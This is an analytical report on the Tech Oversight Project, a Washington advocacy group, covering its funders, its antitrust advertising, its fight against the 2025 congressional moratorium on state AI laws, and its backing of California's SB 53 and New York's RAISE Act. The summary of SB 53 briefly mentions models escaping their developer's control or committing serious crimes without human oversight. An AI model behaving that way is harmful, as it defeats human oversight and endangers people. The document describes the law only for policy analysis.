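# The Tech Oversight Project and its campaigns against Big Tech lobbying and federal preemption of state AI laws

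## The group's launch, funders and first antitrust campaign, 2022 to 2024

The Tech Oversight Project is an advocacy group in Washington, D.C., that campaigns against the power of Big Tech, the largest US technology companies (chiefly Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta). It began in January 2022 by pushing antitrust bills in Congress. It has since expanded into online safety, privacy and artificial intelligence, and in 2025 it joined the fight against the moratorium, a proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. The moratorium was an attempt at preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. A federal statute can displace state laws that conflict with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all, even without setting a national rule.

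Sacha Haworth, the executive director since the launch, came from Democratic campaign politics. According to InfluenceWatch, a directory of advocacy groups published by the conservative Capital Research Center, she had worked for three Democratic organizations, the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, House Majority PAC and the American Bridge 21st Century Foundation. She was also communications director for Kyrsten Sinema's 2018 Senate campaign in Arizona.

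The Tech Oversight Project works much like a campaign press office. Its *About Us* page lists its methods as "research, rapid response, and aggressive media tactics", aimed at Washington and the state legislatures. Rapid response means answering an opponent's claim within hours, while reporters are still writing about it. The group's research is meant for the press as much as for legislators. Within a month of the launch, the technology site Gizmodo had covered the group's report on how the tech giants' priorities had shifted under the threat of antitrust action, according to the group's news page.

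The group is a 501(c)(4), a US nonprofit that may lobby without limit and need not name its donors publicly. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates, and it must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission. Dark money is political spending whose original donors stay undisclosed. Much of it passes through 501(c)(4) groups, which can buy advertisements themselves or give to a super PAC. If they give to a super PAC, its reports show only the nonprofit's name.

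### The launch and the antitrust bills

The group launched on January 18, 2022. Tech giants had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on lobbying, advertising, polling and research, and some of their leading adversaries now planned to use "that same playbook", according to the *Washington Post* story quoted in beSpacific's *Big Tech foes launch ‘campaign-style’ initiative to push for antitrust legislation*. The new group was deliberately modeled on two of its opponents: NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, and the Connected Commerce Council, which also had Big Tech funding. Competition Policy International, an antitrust news service, reported that both had been filling social media feeds and email newsletters with advertisements against regulation. Haworth wanted the new group to be "a direct counterweight to those organizations".

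Amazon spent about $18 million on lobbying in 2020 and Facebook about $20 million, according to the same report. The Tech Oversight Project, intended as a counterweight, spent a little over $1 million in total in 2022, its first year.

The group first campaigned for the American Innovation and Choice Online Act (S. 2992), which Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Chuck Grassley, a Republican, had introduced. The bill targeted self-preferencing, in which a platform favors its own products over those of competitors. Amazon, for instance, sells its own brands and also decides the order in which shoppers see other sellers' goods, while Google owns services that appear in its search results. S. 2992 would have barred the largest platforms from self-preferencing in ways that harmed competition, and from using a seller's private data to compete against that seller. A companion bill, the Open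 App Markets Act, covered Apple's and Google's app stores and would have let developers avoid the stores' own payment systems.

Part of the case for the bills came from a 16-month investigation by the House antitrust subcommittee. Its 450-page report of October 2020 concluded that the platforms' dominance let them distort markets and pick winners and losers. Economic Security Project, one of the group's first funders, relies on that investigation in its policy page *Rein in Big Tech*. Companies that stood to gain from the bills also backed them. The Office of Senator Amy Klobuchar published a letter supporting S. 2992 from more than 35 smaller technology companies, including the review site Yelp and the search engine DuckDuckGo, which both compete with Google.

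The Tech Oversight Project was one of many groups pressing for the two bills. In April 2022 more than 100 advocacy groups and several of those smaller companies held an "Antitrust Day" in support of them, and a truck carrying a cartoon drove to Capitol Hill. Common Dreams (2022) ran a photograph of it from the Tech Oversight Project's Twitter account. In June Fight for the Future began an "Antitrust Summer" for the same bills, relying on grassroots organizing (Common Dreams, 2022).

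On June 16, the Tech Oversight Project (2022) announced a television advertising campaign to run until the end of the month in Arizona, Georgia, New Hampshire, Nevada and Washington, D.C., with digital advertisements in the same places and in Colorado. Haworth called on the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, to keep his promise of a vote.

Two new television spots ended by asking viewers to call their senators about S. 2992. "Rein In" said that a bipartisan supermajority wanted to curb the four companies, that Mark Zuckerberg and Big Tech were spending millions to prevent it, and that senators had to choose between the companies and the public. "Big Tech Taxes", released when US inflation was at a forty-year high, said that small businesses cannot do without Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, and that they pass on the unfair fees these companies charge them, so everyone pays a hidden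 tax. But S. 2992 did not cap fees, and the complaint about them better fits the app store bill, which neither spot mentioned.

The group chose the states based on their Senate races. It had just released a poll by the firm Hart Research in Arizona, Georgia, New Hampshire and Nevada, which it called key Senate battlegrounds. Each had a Democratic senator facing re-election that November, and the group was telling those senators that a vote for the bills would be popular at home. It claimed "overwhelming support" in its announcement but gave no percentage. A poll that an advocacy group releases during its own campaign is also weak evidence of what voters would have thought after hearing the other side.

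Neither bill reached a vote on the Senate floor. Schumer had the power to schedule one, and outside groups kept pressing him to do so. Competition Policy International reported that Fight for the Future was raising money for an advertisement in New York, Schumer's home state. Fight for the Future's director, Evan Greer, pointed out that Democrats held the House, the Senate and the White House, and said that if they failed they would have "no one but themselves to blame". Both bills lapsed when the 117th Congress ended on January 3, 2023.

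Campaigners blamed industry spending. Accountable Tech, an advocacy group on the same side, wrote that Big Tech had spent millions to thwart such legislation. The spending was real, but that account comes from the losing side and omits the Democratic leadership's decision not to hold a vote. The Tech Oversight Project aired advertisements in its chosen states during its first campaign but did not get the vote it had asked for.

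### Who paid for it

The Omidyar Network, the philanthropic venture of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and the advocacy arm of the Economic Security Project supplied most of the money at the launch. Chris Hughes, a Facebook co-founder who had already called for the company's breakup, led the Economic Security Project, a nonprofit, at the time. The *Washington Post* and *The Hill* named these funders in the week the group opened, but their coverage did not include either amount.

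The group's tax returns give the totals. Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofits' filings, has the 2023 return, which includes figures for 2022, and the 2024 return.

| Year | Revenue | Total spending | Pay, benefits and payroll taxes | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $1,100,580 | $1,038,579 | $332,678 | $705,901 |
| 2023 | $782,299 | $600,960 | $391,293 | $209,667 |
| 2024 | $910,105 | $889,146 | $538,224 | $350,922 |

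Nearly all the revenue came from contributions. Costs other than staff were highest in 2022, the year of the television campaign, at $705,901. That total includes any advertisements the group paid for itself. By 2024 pay had become the largest expense. Haworth earned $206,100 that year, the treasurer, Kyle Morse, received $177,274 including benefits, and the communications director earned $116,100. The group had no other employees. It also spent $226,704 on contractors and consultants and $49,200 on research and polling.

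Haworth and Morse sit on the three-member board with Dan Geldon, who took no pay from the group itself. The group counted none of its directors as independent in its 2023 return. A year later it counted one, evidently Geldon, since the other two are employees. It also reported that the independent director approves the salaries of all three staff. Three-member boards are common in small nonprofits, but here it means that one person outside the staff checks the people who run the group.

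Haworth is also president, and Geldon treasurer, of the No Big Tech Money Project, a related 501(c)(4) that asks politicians to refuse support from Facebook, Google, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. Gizmodo reported that the pledge had no signers when it began in 2023. Candidates who signed were bound for all later campaigns too. According to Siviq's *No Big Tech Money Project* page, the organization took in $280,000 in 2023 and nothing in 2024. The Tech Oversight Project's tax return shows that it gave $30,000 of the 2023 total.

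The pledge project's board also includes a Luther Lowe. A University of Utah biography describes a man of that name as Yelp's senior vice president of public policy and one of Google's most persistent antagonists. The tax return does not give the board member's employer, so only the name connects the two. If they are the same person, an executive of a company in direct commercial conflict with Google helped oversee a campaign against Google's political money.

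The sources of the group's contributions are much harder to trace than its spending. The Omidyar Network's published list of grants includes one to the Tech Oversight Project, for $150,000, approved on December 1, 2023. That is about 5 percent of the $2.79 million in contributions the group reported from 2022 through 2024. If Omidyar was a main funder at the launch, it must have given more. An earlier grant could have dropped off the list, which covers what Omidyar calls current investments.

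The two launch funders were also financially linked. Economic Security Project Action, the advocacy arm of the Economic Security Project, received $400,000 from Omidyar in November 2023, and a second list from the Omidyar Network shows another $750,000 in December 2022. Some of the Tech Oversight Project's allies also receive Omidyar money. Accountable Tech received two Omidyar grants in 2023, totaling $350,000. Shared funding is common among advocacy groups and does not make their views insincere, but a long list of coalition partners can make their financial support look broader than it is.

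In 2024, Omidyar led a consortium of philanthropies that invested in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, according to Omidyar Network's *Who We Are* page. A funder of the group therefore acquired a financial interest in an AI company shortly before the group began working on AI law. Nothing connects that investment to any position the group has taken.

The 2023 return lists another funding channel, Safe Tech Strategies LLC, which the tax authorities treat as part of its parent organization. The company had $200,000 of income that year, equal to about a quarter of the group's revenue. The return describes its activity as "advocacy" and does not identify who paid it.

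### "Supported by everyday people"

The group's About Us page ends with the line "Proudly supported by everyday people who want to hold Big Tech accountable." The group surely has some small donors, because it has taken donations through its website since its first week, using ActBlue, the payment platform most Democratic campaigns use. The tax returns do not separate small gifts from large ones, so nobody outside the group can work out what share of its money comes from small donors.

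The tax returns suggest that the Tech Oversight Project relied on a few large donors. Groups that depend on small gifts have to spend money to keep soliciting them. In 2024 the project reported $22,106 in fundraising costs, which consisted of a portion of its officers' pay, the payroll tax on it, and $4 in office expenses. It paid no professional fundraisers. It also had to attach a schedule of contributors, which the tax agency requires when any one donor gives $5,000 or more in a year. Press reports from the launch identified the main funders as organizations tied to the founders of eBay and Facebook. Together, this evidence makes the line on the website misleading as a description of where the money came from, at least in the early years.

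### Criticism from the right and from the industry

InfluenceWatch calls the group "left-of-center" based on its funders, its use of ActBlue and Haworth's career. Those facts are undisputed, but they are evidence about the group's people more than its program. S. 2992 had a Republican co-sponsor, and the 2022 campaign put pressure on a Democratic majority leader and on states where Democratic senators were running. A group working mainly for the Democratic Party's advantage would have had little reason to remind swing-state voters, five months before an election, of a popular bill that the Democratic Senate had not passed. The profile is also dated. Its references were all accessed in January 2022, so it describes the group's plans in its first week.

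The Tech Oversight Project's own material does not answer the points about staff and funders. The nearest thing to a reply is a statement on its website that the vast majority of "Democrats, Republicans, and Independents" are sick of Big Tech's conduct, which is a claim about public opinion.

InfluenceWatch also charges that the group supports "online censorship" under the name of safeguards for children and families. The phrase it quotes, about safety from harassment, hate crimes and disinformation, does not show that by itself. Another version of the homepage is stronger evidence, because it listed "repercussions for spreading disinformation and failure to remove bad actors" among the Tech Oversight Project's goals. A law that punished platforms for leaving false statements up would push them to delete lawful speech, and people well outside the American right object to such laws for that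 reason. Still, this goal was one line on a website, not tied to any bill, and the group spent 2022 on antitrust. The current About Us page does not mention disinformation.

In NetChoice's *Why Republicans are swearing off taking Big Tech money*, its general counsel, Carl Szabo, responded to a pledge by Republican members of Congress to refuse donations from certain tech companies. He objected that if politicians turn away only a handful of named firms, those firms' competitors keep their access. The same objection applies to the later No Big Tech Money pledge, which has the same design, and Yelp's interest in the antitrust bills shows that this is a practical concern. Szabo also complained that the Republican list left out Microsoft, but the later pledge includes it.

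### The group's own disclosure

In its June 2022 announcement, the group attacked "dark money TV ads" against the antitrust bills and named nine organizations, including NetChoice, as industry front groups financed by Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon. The group's own campaign was also partly dark money by the ordinary definition, because the advertisements it announced came from a 501(c)(4) that does not publish its donors. The public copies of that organization's 2023 and 2024 returns show the word "RESTRICTED" in place of each contributor's name, address and amount.

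Some differences favor the group. The press knew its two main funders from the first day, and Omidyar lists at least one grant with a date and an amount. Haworth has never hidden which side the group is on, whereas front groups are criticized for presenting a company's interest as someone else's. The sums are also small compared with what the companies spend. These differences affect how much harm the secrecy does, but about 95 percent of the group's contributions over three years still cannot be matched to a published grant.

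The contrast grew sharper when the group turned to AI super PACs. In April 2026, on the day new Federal Election Commission filings became public, the Tech Oversight Project (2026) condemned "a small handful of powerful Big Tech CEOs" for their election spending. It could identify those donors because super PACs have to report them. The group's latest tax return on Siviq covers 2024, before the fight over the moratorium. It does not name the group's donors, so an opponent could not use it to criticize them in the same way. The law allows the group to withhold the names but does not require it to.

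## The campaign against the ten-year ban on state AI laws, May to July 2025

House Republicans put the moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget bill containing President Trump's tax and spending program. Supporters of the moratorium rewrote it at least five times in seven weeks before the Senate removed it. The Tech Oversight Project announced its opposition the day after the first text appeared and opposed the moratorium throughout.

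### The House text and the claim about child abuse images

The first version, in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025) of May 11, was a direct ban. For ten years, no state or local government could enforce any existing or new law "regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. An automated decision system could be any process derived from statistical modeling or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation and materially influences a human decision, which would include many credit scores.

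The text had exceptions for laws that mainly help companies deploy AI, laws that streamline permits or procurement for it, laws that treat AI like other technology doing a comparable job, and reasonable fees. But the drafters joined these conditions with "and", so on a literal reading a law had to meet all of them to survive. An ordinary consumer protection statute would fail that test because its main purpose is not to help companies deploy AI. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said states could still enforce consumer protection laws that did not target AI, according to *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, a report from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The law professor Gabriel Weil (2025), in *The House Reconciliation Bill’s AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, found no support in the text for such a general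 exemption.

On May 12 the Tech Oversight Project (2025) called the provision "a massive handout to Big Tech". It said the bill would nullify existing state laws, including those on AI-made child sexual abuse material, discrimination in hiring, election deepfakes and scams.

The claim about child abuse material was a fair reading of the bill as it stood that day. The committee's text had no exception for criminal law, so state laws against AI-made abuse images were at risk. "Nullify" was slightly too strong, since the ban would have made those laws unenforceable without repealing them, and federal prosecutors could still have brought cases under federal law. A state could have argued that its law regulated images and not AI systems, but it would have had to persuade a court.

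Ten days later the claim no longer held for criminal law. Before the House passed the bill 215 to 214 on May 22, Republicans exempted any provision of state law that carries a criminal penalty. AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI legislation, reproduces the wording. A committee spokesperson told IAPP that the changes were important for enforcing laws on child sexual abuse material, which suggests that the committee had seen the same gap. Under the exemption, state prosecutors could have kept bringing charges, but civil suits and civil penalties under the same laws remained at risk.

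The Senate's June version dropped the criminal exemption, as Iskandar Haykel (2025) pointed out in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that lobbied against the moratorium. The moratorium could have blocked a Utah law that extends the definition of child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank.

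On May 19 the Tech Oversight Project published *Plot to Thwart State A.I. Laws Draws Condemnation From All Corners* (2025), a collection of criticism of the ban. It quoted a letter from 40 state attorneys general of both parties, another from 141 civil society organizations, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. A roundup like this gives reporters people to call and shows wavering legislators that opposition is broad. It also quoted Gus Rossi, the director of public policy at the Omidyar Network, who had told the news site CalMatters that "the action is in the states". The group gave Rossi's title but did not mention that Omidyar was one of its funders. The attorneys general carried far more weight than Rossi, but the group should have told readers of the connection.

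### Why the Senate tied the ban to broadband money

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, in which a minority blocks a vote by keeping debate open. Budget reconciliation is a procedure for tax and spending bills that limits debate, so a simple majority is enough. Republicans held 53 seats. Weil thought the moratorium would almost certainly fail as an ordinary bill, which may explain why its supporters chose reconciliation.

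Under the Byrd rule, each provision passed through this procedure must change federal spending or revenue, and the change must not be "merely incidental" to some other policy. The Senate parliamentarian advises on which provisions break the rule. If the presiding officer rules against one, its supporters need 60 votes to overturn the ruling. In 2021 the parliamentarian advised against including a minimum wage increase because its main purpose was to change labor policy, even though it would have had large effects on the federal budget.

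The House had paired the moratorium with $500 million for AI and other computer systems at the Commerce Department. Weil argued that upgrading one department's computers could not plausibly require a nationwide ban on enforcing state AI laws. The National Conference of State Legislatures had also said the provision violated the rule, and the Tech Oversight Project included the conference's statement in the May roundup.

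Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a funding condition. The committee's text of June 5 withheld broadband money from states that regulated AI, according to Axios' *Senate Commerce reconciliation ties AI ban to broadband funds* (2025). The money came from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which pays for internet connections in underserved areas. BEAD already had $42.45 billion, and the bill would add $500 million. On June 21 the parliamentarian ruled that the moratorium could stay in the bill.

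Cruz called the arrangement voluntary because only states that wanted part of the new $500 million would have to pause their AI laws. Adam Conner and Nicole Alvarez of the Center for American Progress disputed this in *The Senate’s AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025). The draft applied the condition to money under "this section", a section of federal law that governs the whole program. The Commerce Department could therefore have withheld a state's share of the original $42.45 billion even if the state never asked for new money.

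The parliamentarian reopened the ruling on June 26, and Republicans published another version the next day. The new version largely limited the risk to states that accepted some of the new money, but those states would still have risked their entire BEAD allocation. Montana and New York were due to receive similar amounts, but Montana's allocation equaled 22 percent of its state budget and New York's 0.3 percent, according to *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, in the online publication Obsolete. The pressure to give up AI laws would have been strongest in rural states, many of them Republican.

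Cruz's solution to the Byrd rule gave opponents a new argument that mattered to senators with little interest in AI. The Tech Oversight Project signed a letter organized by Demand Progress, *Senate AI Moratorium Worse Than House Version*, whose organizers said that states now had to choose between broadband and "AI lawlessness". It signed two more coalition letters, on June 27 and June 30. Tech Oversight California, the name under which the group works on California legislation, also signed the June 27 letter separately. Both letters had many signers, including child safety organizations, unions and conservative family groups.

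### The patchwork argument

Supporters of the moratorium argued that differing state laws burden companies and slow innovation, so one national rule should replace them. This is often called the patchwork argument. In *76% of Voters Prefer a Single National AI Development Policy* (2025), TechNet, a trade association whose members include OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon, counted more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures that year, many of them incompatible. Cruz presented the provision as a way to beat China. Doug Kelly, who leads the American Edge Project, a lobbying group with funding from Meta, told the Texas Tribune that "a fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down." American Edge said it was spending at least $1 million on advertising for the moratorium, more than the Tech Oversight Project spent in all of 2024.

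The count of 1,000 overstates the problem, because most introduced bills never become law. Obsolete's reporter also asked supporters of the moratorium for two state laws that a company could not both obey. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group, cited 57 different definitions of AI in state legislation but no contradictory duties. Companies can usually follow the strictest law everywhere, but compliance still costs money, and startups have fewer lawyers than Google to handle it. Haykel, writing for an organization that opposed the moratorium, conceded that uniform federal rules would reduce compliance costs for small firms and could help American companies compete abroad.

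The moratorium's main weakness was that it contained no national rule. Obernolte had said in February that "we can't preempt something with nothing", but the House bill he defended did that. The Senate version might not even have produced uniformity, because California or New York could have refused the money and kept its laws, and companies would still have complied with them.

After the vote, the Tech Oversight Project said the tech lobby had offered Congress "a false choice: safety or global competitiveness". It is possible to have both, but this is not an answer to the complaint about compliance costs. On June 30 Haworth had come closer to stating the main objection by saying the industry's "national strategy" meant "no strategy whatsoever".

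### A poll and a petition

The group released a national poll on June 11, while the Senate was working on its text. Public Policy Polling had surveyed 541 registered voters on June 3 and 4. The Tech Oversight Project's *National Survey Results* (2025) covers opinions of five technology executives, support for a "Big Tech tax", and whether voters thought the executives courted Trump out of conviction or to please him, but it has no question about the moratorium. The tax had 72 percent support, in response to a question about making companies "pay their fair share", wording that invites agreement.

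The poll question closest to the moratorium asked whom voters trusted most to make policy on technology such as AI. Twenty-eight percent chose the states, 24 percent the federal government and 7 percent Big Tech executives, while 41 percent were unsure. In its announcement, the Tech Oversight Project (2025) combined the state and federal figures and reported that 52 percent trusted one or the other over the executives. But the moratorium set the states against the federal government, and the four-point gap between them was no larger than the poll's sampling error.

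Other organizations did ask about state AI laws, and their results depended heavily on the wording. On the same two days, Morning Consult polled 2,065 people for TechNet. TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Toplines Document* (2025) reports that, after hearing about AI development laws, 76 percent preferred a single national policy and 24 percent wanted each state to have its own. But Congress was not offering a national policy. The Institute for Family Studies asked about the provision itself and found strong opposition, which it reported in *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025). The institute opposed the moratorium, so it too had a stake in the answer.

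On June 17, the child advocacy organization Common Sense Media announced a petition with more than 60,000 names asking the Senate to remove the ban. It coordinated the effort with Consumer Reports, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Accountable Tech, Public Citizen and others, according to *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* (2025). The Tech Oversight Project and Tech Oversight California appear in a separate list of supporters.

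### The compromise and its collapse

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the most prominent Republican opponent of the ban. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act, which protects artists from AI imitations of their voices and likenesses, and she did not want Congress to suspend it. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed on a version that cut the ban from ten years to five and exempted state laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, deceptive practices and the use of a person's name or likeness.

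A state law qualified for the exemptions only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The law firm Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025) explains that critics expected years of litigation over those words. A law against AI voice cloning, for example, burdens AI more than other technology because it was written to control AI, so the more closely a law targeted an AI problem, the more likely it was to fail the test. Opponents argued that even the ELVIS Act might not survive.

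In the Tech Oversight Project's (2025) response on June 30, Haworth called the agreement a "terrible deal" that "all but ensures kids will not be protected online", and said Congress should be encouraging oversight, "not AI amnesty". The statement did not mention the burden test, the best evidence for its claim about children, although the coalition letter the group signed that day explained the test in detail. The office of Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, circulated Haworth's statement with those of twelve other opponents in the committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*.

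Blackburn abandoned the deal less than 24 hours after making it. She said the provision could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and joined Cantwell in proposing an amendment to strike the moratorium. Early on July 1, the Senate adopted the amendment by 99 to 1. It then passed the rest of the bill by 51 to 50, and Trump signed the bill on July 4.

### What the 99 votes meant

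Haworth called the vote evidence that "Congress will overwhelmingly choose to take on Big Tech's biggest harms" when it gets the chance. The idea had obvious appeal for a group whose antitrust bills never reached the Senate floor in 2022. Turner Loesel, on the other side of the debate, drew a similar conclusion in *The Senate Flashed a Yellow Light on AI* (2025). Loesel thought the vote was a blow to the technology industry and predicted that a separate moratorium bill would have no chance of passing.

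The vote count is a poor measure of what senators thought about preemption. After the deal collapsed, Cruz, who had written the Senate's moratorium, voted to remove it and urged colleagues to do the same. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against removal, but he was voting against every amendment, according to *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, so his vote shows little support for the ban.

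The week before the vote, the Texas Tribune found that most of the 47 Democrats seemed ready to strike the provision, and named Blackburn, Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson as its firmest Republican opponents. Those four and all 47 Democrats would have made 51 votes. A few other Republicans had doubts, so the true number of opponents was probably somewhat higher, but it was far below the 99 votes to strike it.

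The Center for American Progress, which had campaigned against the moratorium, warned in November 2025 against reading the vote as near-unanimous opposition to preemption in the Senate. It attributed the moratorium's failure to poor drafting and to the awkward form that the reconciliation rules had forced on it. The warning is more credible coming from an opponent of the ban, which had every reason to present the vote as decisive. Republican leaders were by then considering another attempt. Outside reconciliation they would need 60 votes in the Senate, but they could also write a cleaner bill and offer federal standards in return.

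### The group's part in the result

Blackburn's decision to drop the compromise was the turning point, and she had been under pressure from several groups. AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban on State* (2025) attributes the ban's defeat mostly to conservatives. Republican governors, state lawmakers and attorneys general opposed the ban, as did the Heritage Foundation, and 17 of the governors wrote to the party's leaders in Congress the week before the vote. The activist Mike Davis urged viewers of Steve Bannon's program to call their senators, and texted Trump to advise staying neutral. Unlike the Tech Oversight Project, these conservatives could threaten Republican senators with political trouble in their home state.

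Advocacy groups also had an effect. *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (Axios, 2025) credits them with warning that all the broadband money was at risk and with attacking the loophole in the compromise. Axios quoted Anna Aurilio of the Economic Security Project, an early funder of the Tech Oversight Project, but neither Axios nor AP mentioned the Tech Oversight Project itself. Press work can influence coverage without being mentioned in it, so the omissions do not prove that the group had no effect, but they make it hard to argue that it had a large one.

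The group also worked on other issues during this period. Two of the seven items on its *News & Updates* page from April 30 to June 11 deal mainly with the moratorium. The others cover subjects including a Google antitrust trial, a cryptocurrency bill and Meta's lobbying in Colorado. The letters and petition the group joined would have gone ahead without it, because larger organizations ran them.

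The Tech Oversight Project's tone did not suit the Republican senators who mattered most. In May Haworth mocked "the so-called 'state's rights' party", and in its June 30 statement the group questioned whether Republicans were "truly serious" about holding tech companies accountable. Haworth and Davis both used the phrase "AI amnesty", but Davis used it on a program that Republican voters watched.

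## State AI safety and child-safety bills the group has backed, 2025 and 2026

The moratorium would have suspended the kind of law that the Tech Oversight Project was trying to get states to pass. In 2025 the group supported California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which both dealt with frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time). Both bills became law that year, but only after legislators weakened them. The group also backed a children's online safety bill in Colorado after it had failed.

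### California's SB 53

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have made developers test their most powerful models for hazardous capabilities before release. Newsom then asked a group of researchers for recommendations, and Wiener revised a narrower bill, SB 53, to match their June 2025 report (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*). Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, and it took effect in January 2026.

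The law covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Smaller frontier developers must provide a more basic report on each model.

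All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

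Large developers that break the rules, including their own published commitments, face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Because the law sets no safety standard of its own, California cannot fine a company for making weak commitments, which gives companies a reason to promise little.

Earlier drafts were stricter. To address opponents' concerns, legislators dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025). They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so the law does not protect outside auditors or red-teamers, who probe a model for dangerous behavior.

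Another late change to SB 53 barred cities and counties from regulating frontier models, so the group supported a bill with its own preemption clause in the same year that it fought preemption in Congress. The two positions are compatible because SB 53, unlike the moratorium, replaced the rules it displaced with another. They show that the group objects more to losing regulation than to one level of government overriding another.

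The committee listed Tech Oversight California among more than 50 organizations supporting the bill. The three sponsors, which in California are organizations that help develop a bill and push it through the legislature, were Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, the state affiliate of one of the Tech Oversight Project's first funders. The list gives little indication of how much work Tech Oversight California did on the bill.

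In the comments Lima-Strong quoted, Haworth, speaking for Tech Oversight California, called the law "a key victory" and praised it for protecting whistleblowers, but did not mention the contractors. Anthropic supported the bill and Meta called the law "a positive step", while two trade groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), asked Newsom to veto the bill.

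CCIA, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce argued that revenue was the wrong test, because a small company can build a dangerous model. They cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and Newsom's own advisers had given the same warning. This is a serious objection, though smaller frontier developers must still report incidents. Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz worried that the law would squeeze out startups and entrench the biggest companies. An antitrust group ought to take that concern seriously, but it is a weak argument against this law because few startups earn $500 million a year.

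### New York's RAISE Act

The group was more active in New York. It signed a coalition letter for the RAISE Act in November 2025, and in December it worked with the advocacy group ParentsTogether to organize a letter from more than 150 parents to Governor Kathy Hochul, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2025).

The version of the bill that the legislature passed in June gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation of its transparency rules and up to $30 million for later ones. CCIA (2025) urged Hochul to veto the bill, arguing that it would hold developers responsible for what other people did with their models, even when the developers had no control over it.

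On December 15, Haworth called on Hochul to sign the bill "as passed by the legislature" (Tech Oversight Project, *New York Parents, Young People Mount Final Push*, 2025). Hochul instead proposed replacing the whole text with California's wording, and legislators negotiated some stronger measures back in, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). A New York governor can get such changes through a chapter amendment, in which the governor agrees to sign a bill if lawmakers promise to amend it right away. The New York Law Journal (2025) concluded that the result did not go substantively further than SB 53, and that lobbying by technology companies had led Hochul to soften the bill.

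Under the deal, the law covers companies with more than $500 million in revenue and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The deal kept the 72-hour deadline but lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. Only the attorney general can sue to enforce the law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. Legislators introduced the amending bill on January 6, 2026.

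Haworth called the signing "a key victory for the growing movement", the same phrase she had used for SB 53. The law was still an achievement for its supporters, since Hochul could have vetoed the bill, and New York's reporting deadline is much shorter than California's. But the Tech Oversight Project's announcement, five days after the group had campaigned against a rewrite, did not mention the rewrite or the 90 percent cut in maximum fines.

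Hochul said the rewrite created "a unified benchmark" between two leading technology states. That helps defenders of state laws because it weakens the argument that those laws form a patchwork, at least for frontier models.

### From antitrust to AI safety

The Tech Oversight Project presents its campaigns as a single effort to hold Big Tech accountable for the damage it causes. Some of these companies also develop frontier AI models, and the same trade associations oppose both AI and social media bills. AI was a natural extension of the group's work, which specializes in attacking Big Tech's lobbying.

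The coalition letter the group signed in November said the RAISE Act would provide protections "that we failed to enact when social media was first released". The parents' letter likewise described the bill as a matter of children's safety. The comparison with social media is a reasonable argument for acting early, but it is misleading as a description of the bill, which deals with catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and large-scale automated crime. The bill's definitions of risk resemble California's, which set a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. A chatbot encouraging one teenager to self-harm would fall far short of that threshold.

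Organizations that work mainly on catastrophic risk, including the Future of Life Institute and Redwood Research, also supported SB 53. They worry mainly about what a powerful model could do, whoever builds it, while the Tech Oversight Project focuses on the power and conduct of particular companies, such as Google and Meta. Both kinds of group can support a law aimed at the largest developers, but a dangerous model from a small company, which such a law could miss, would concern the catastrophic-risk groups much more.

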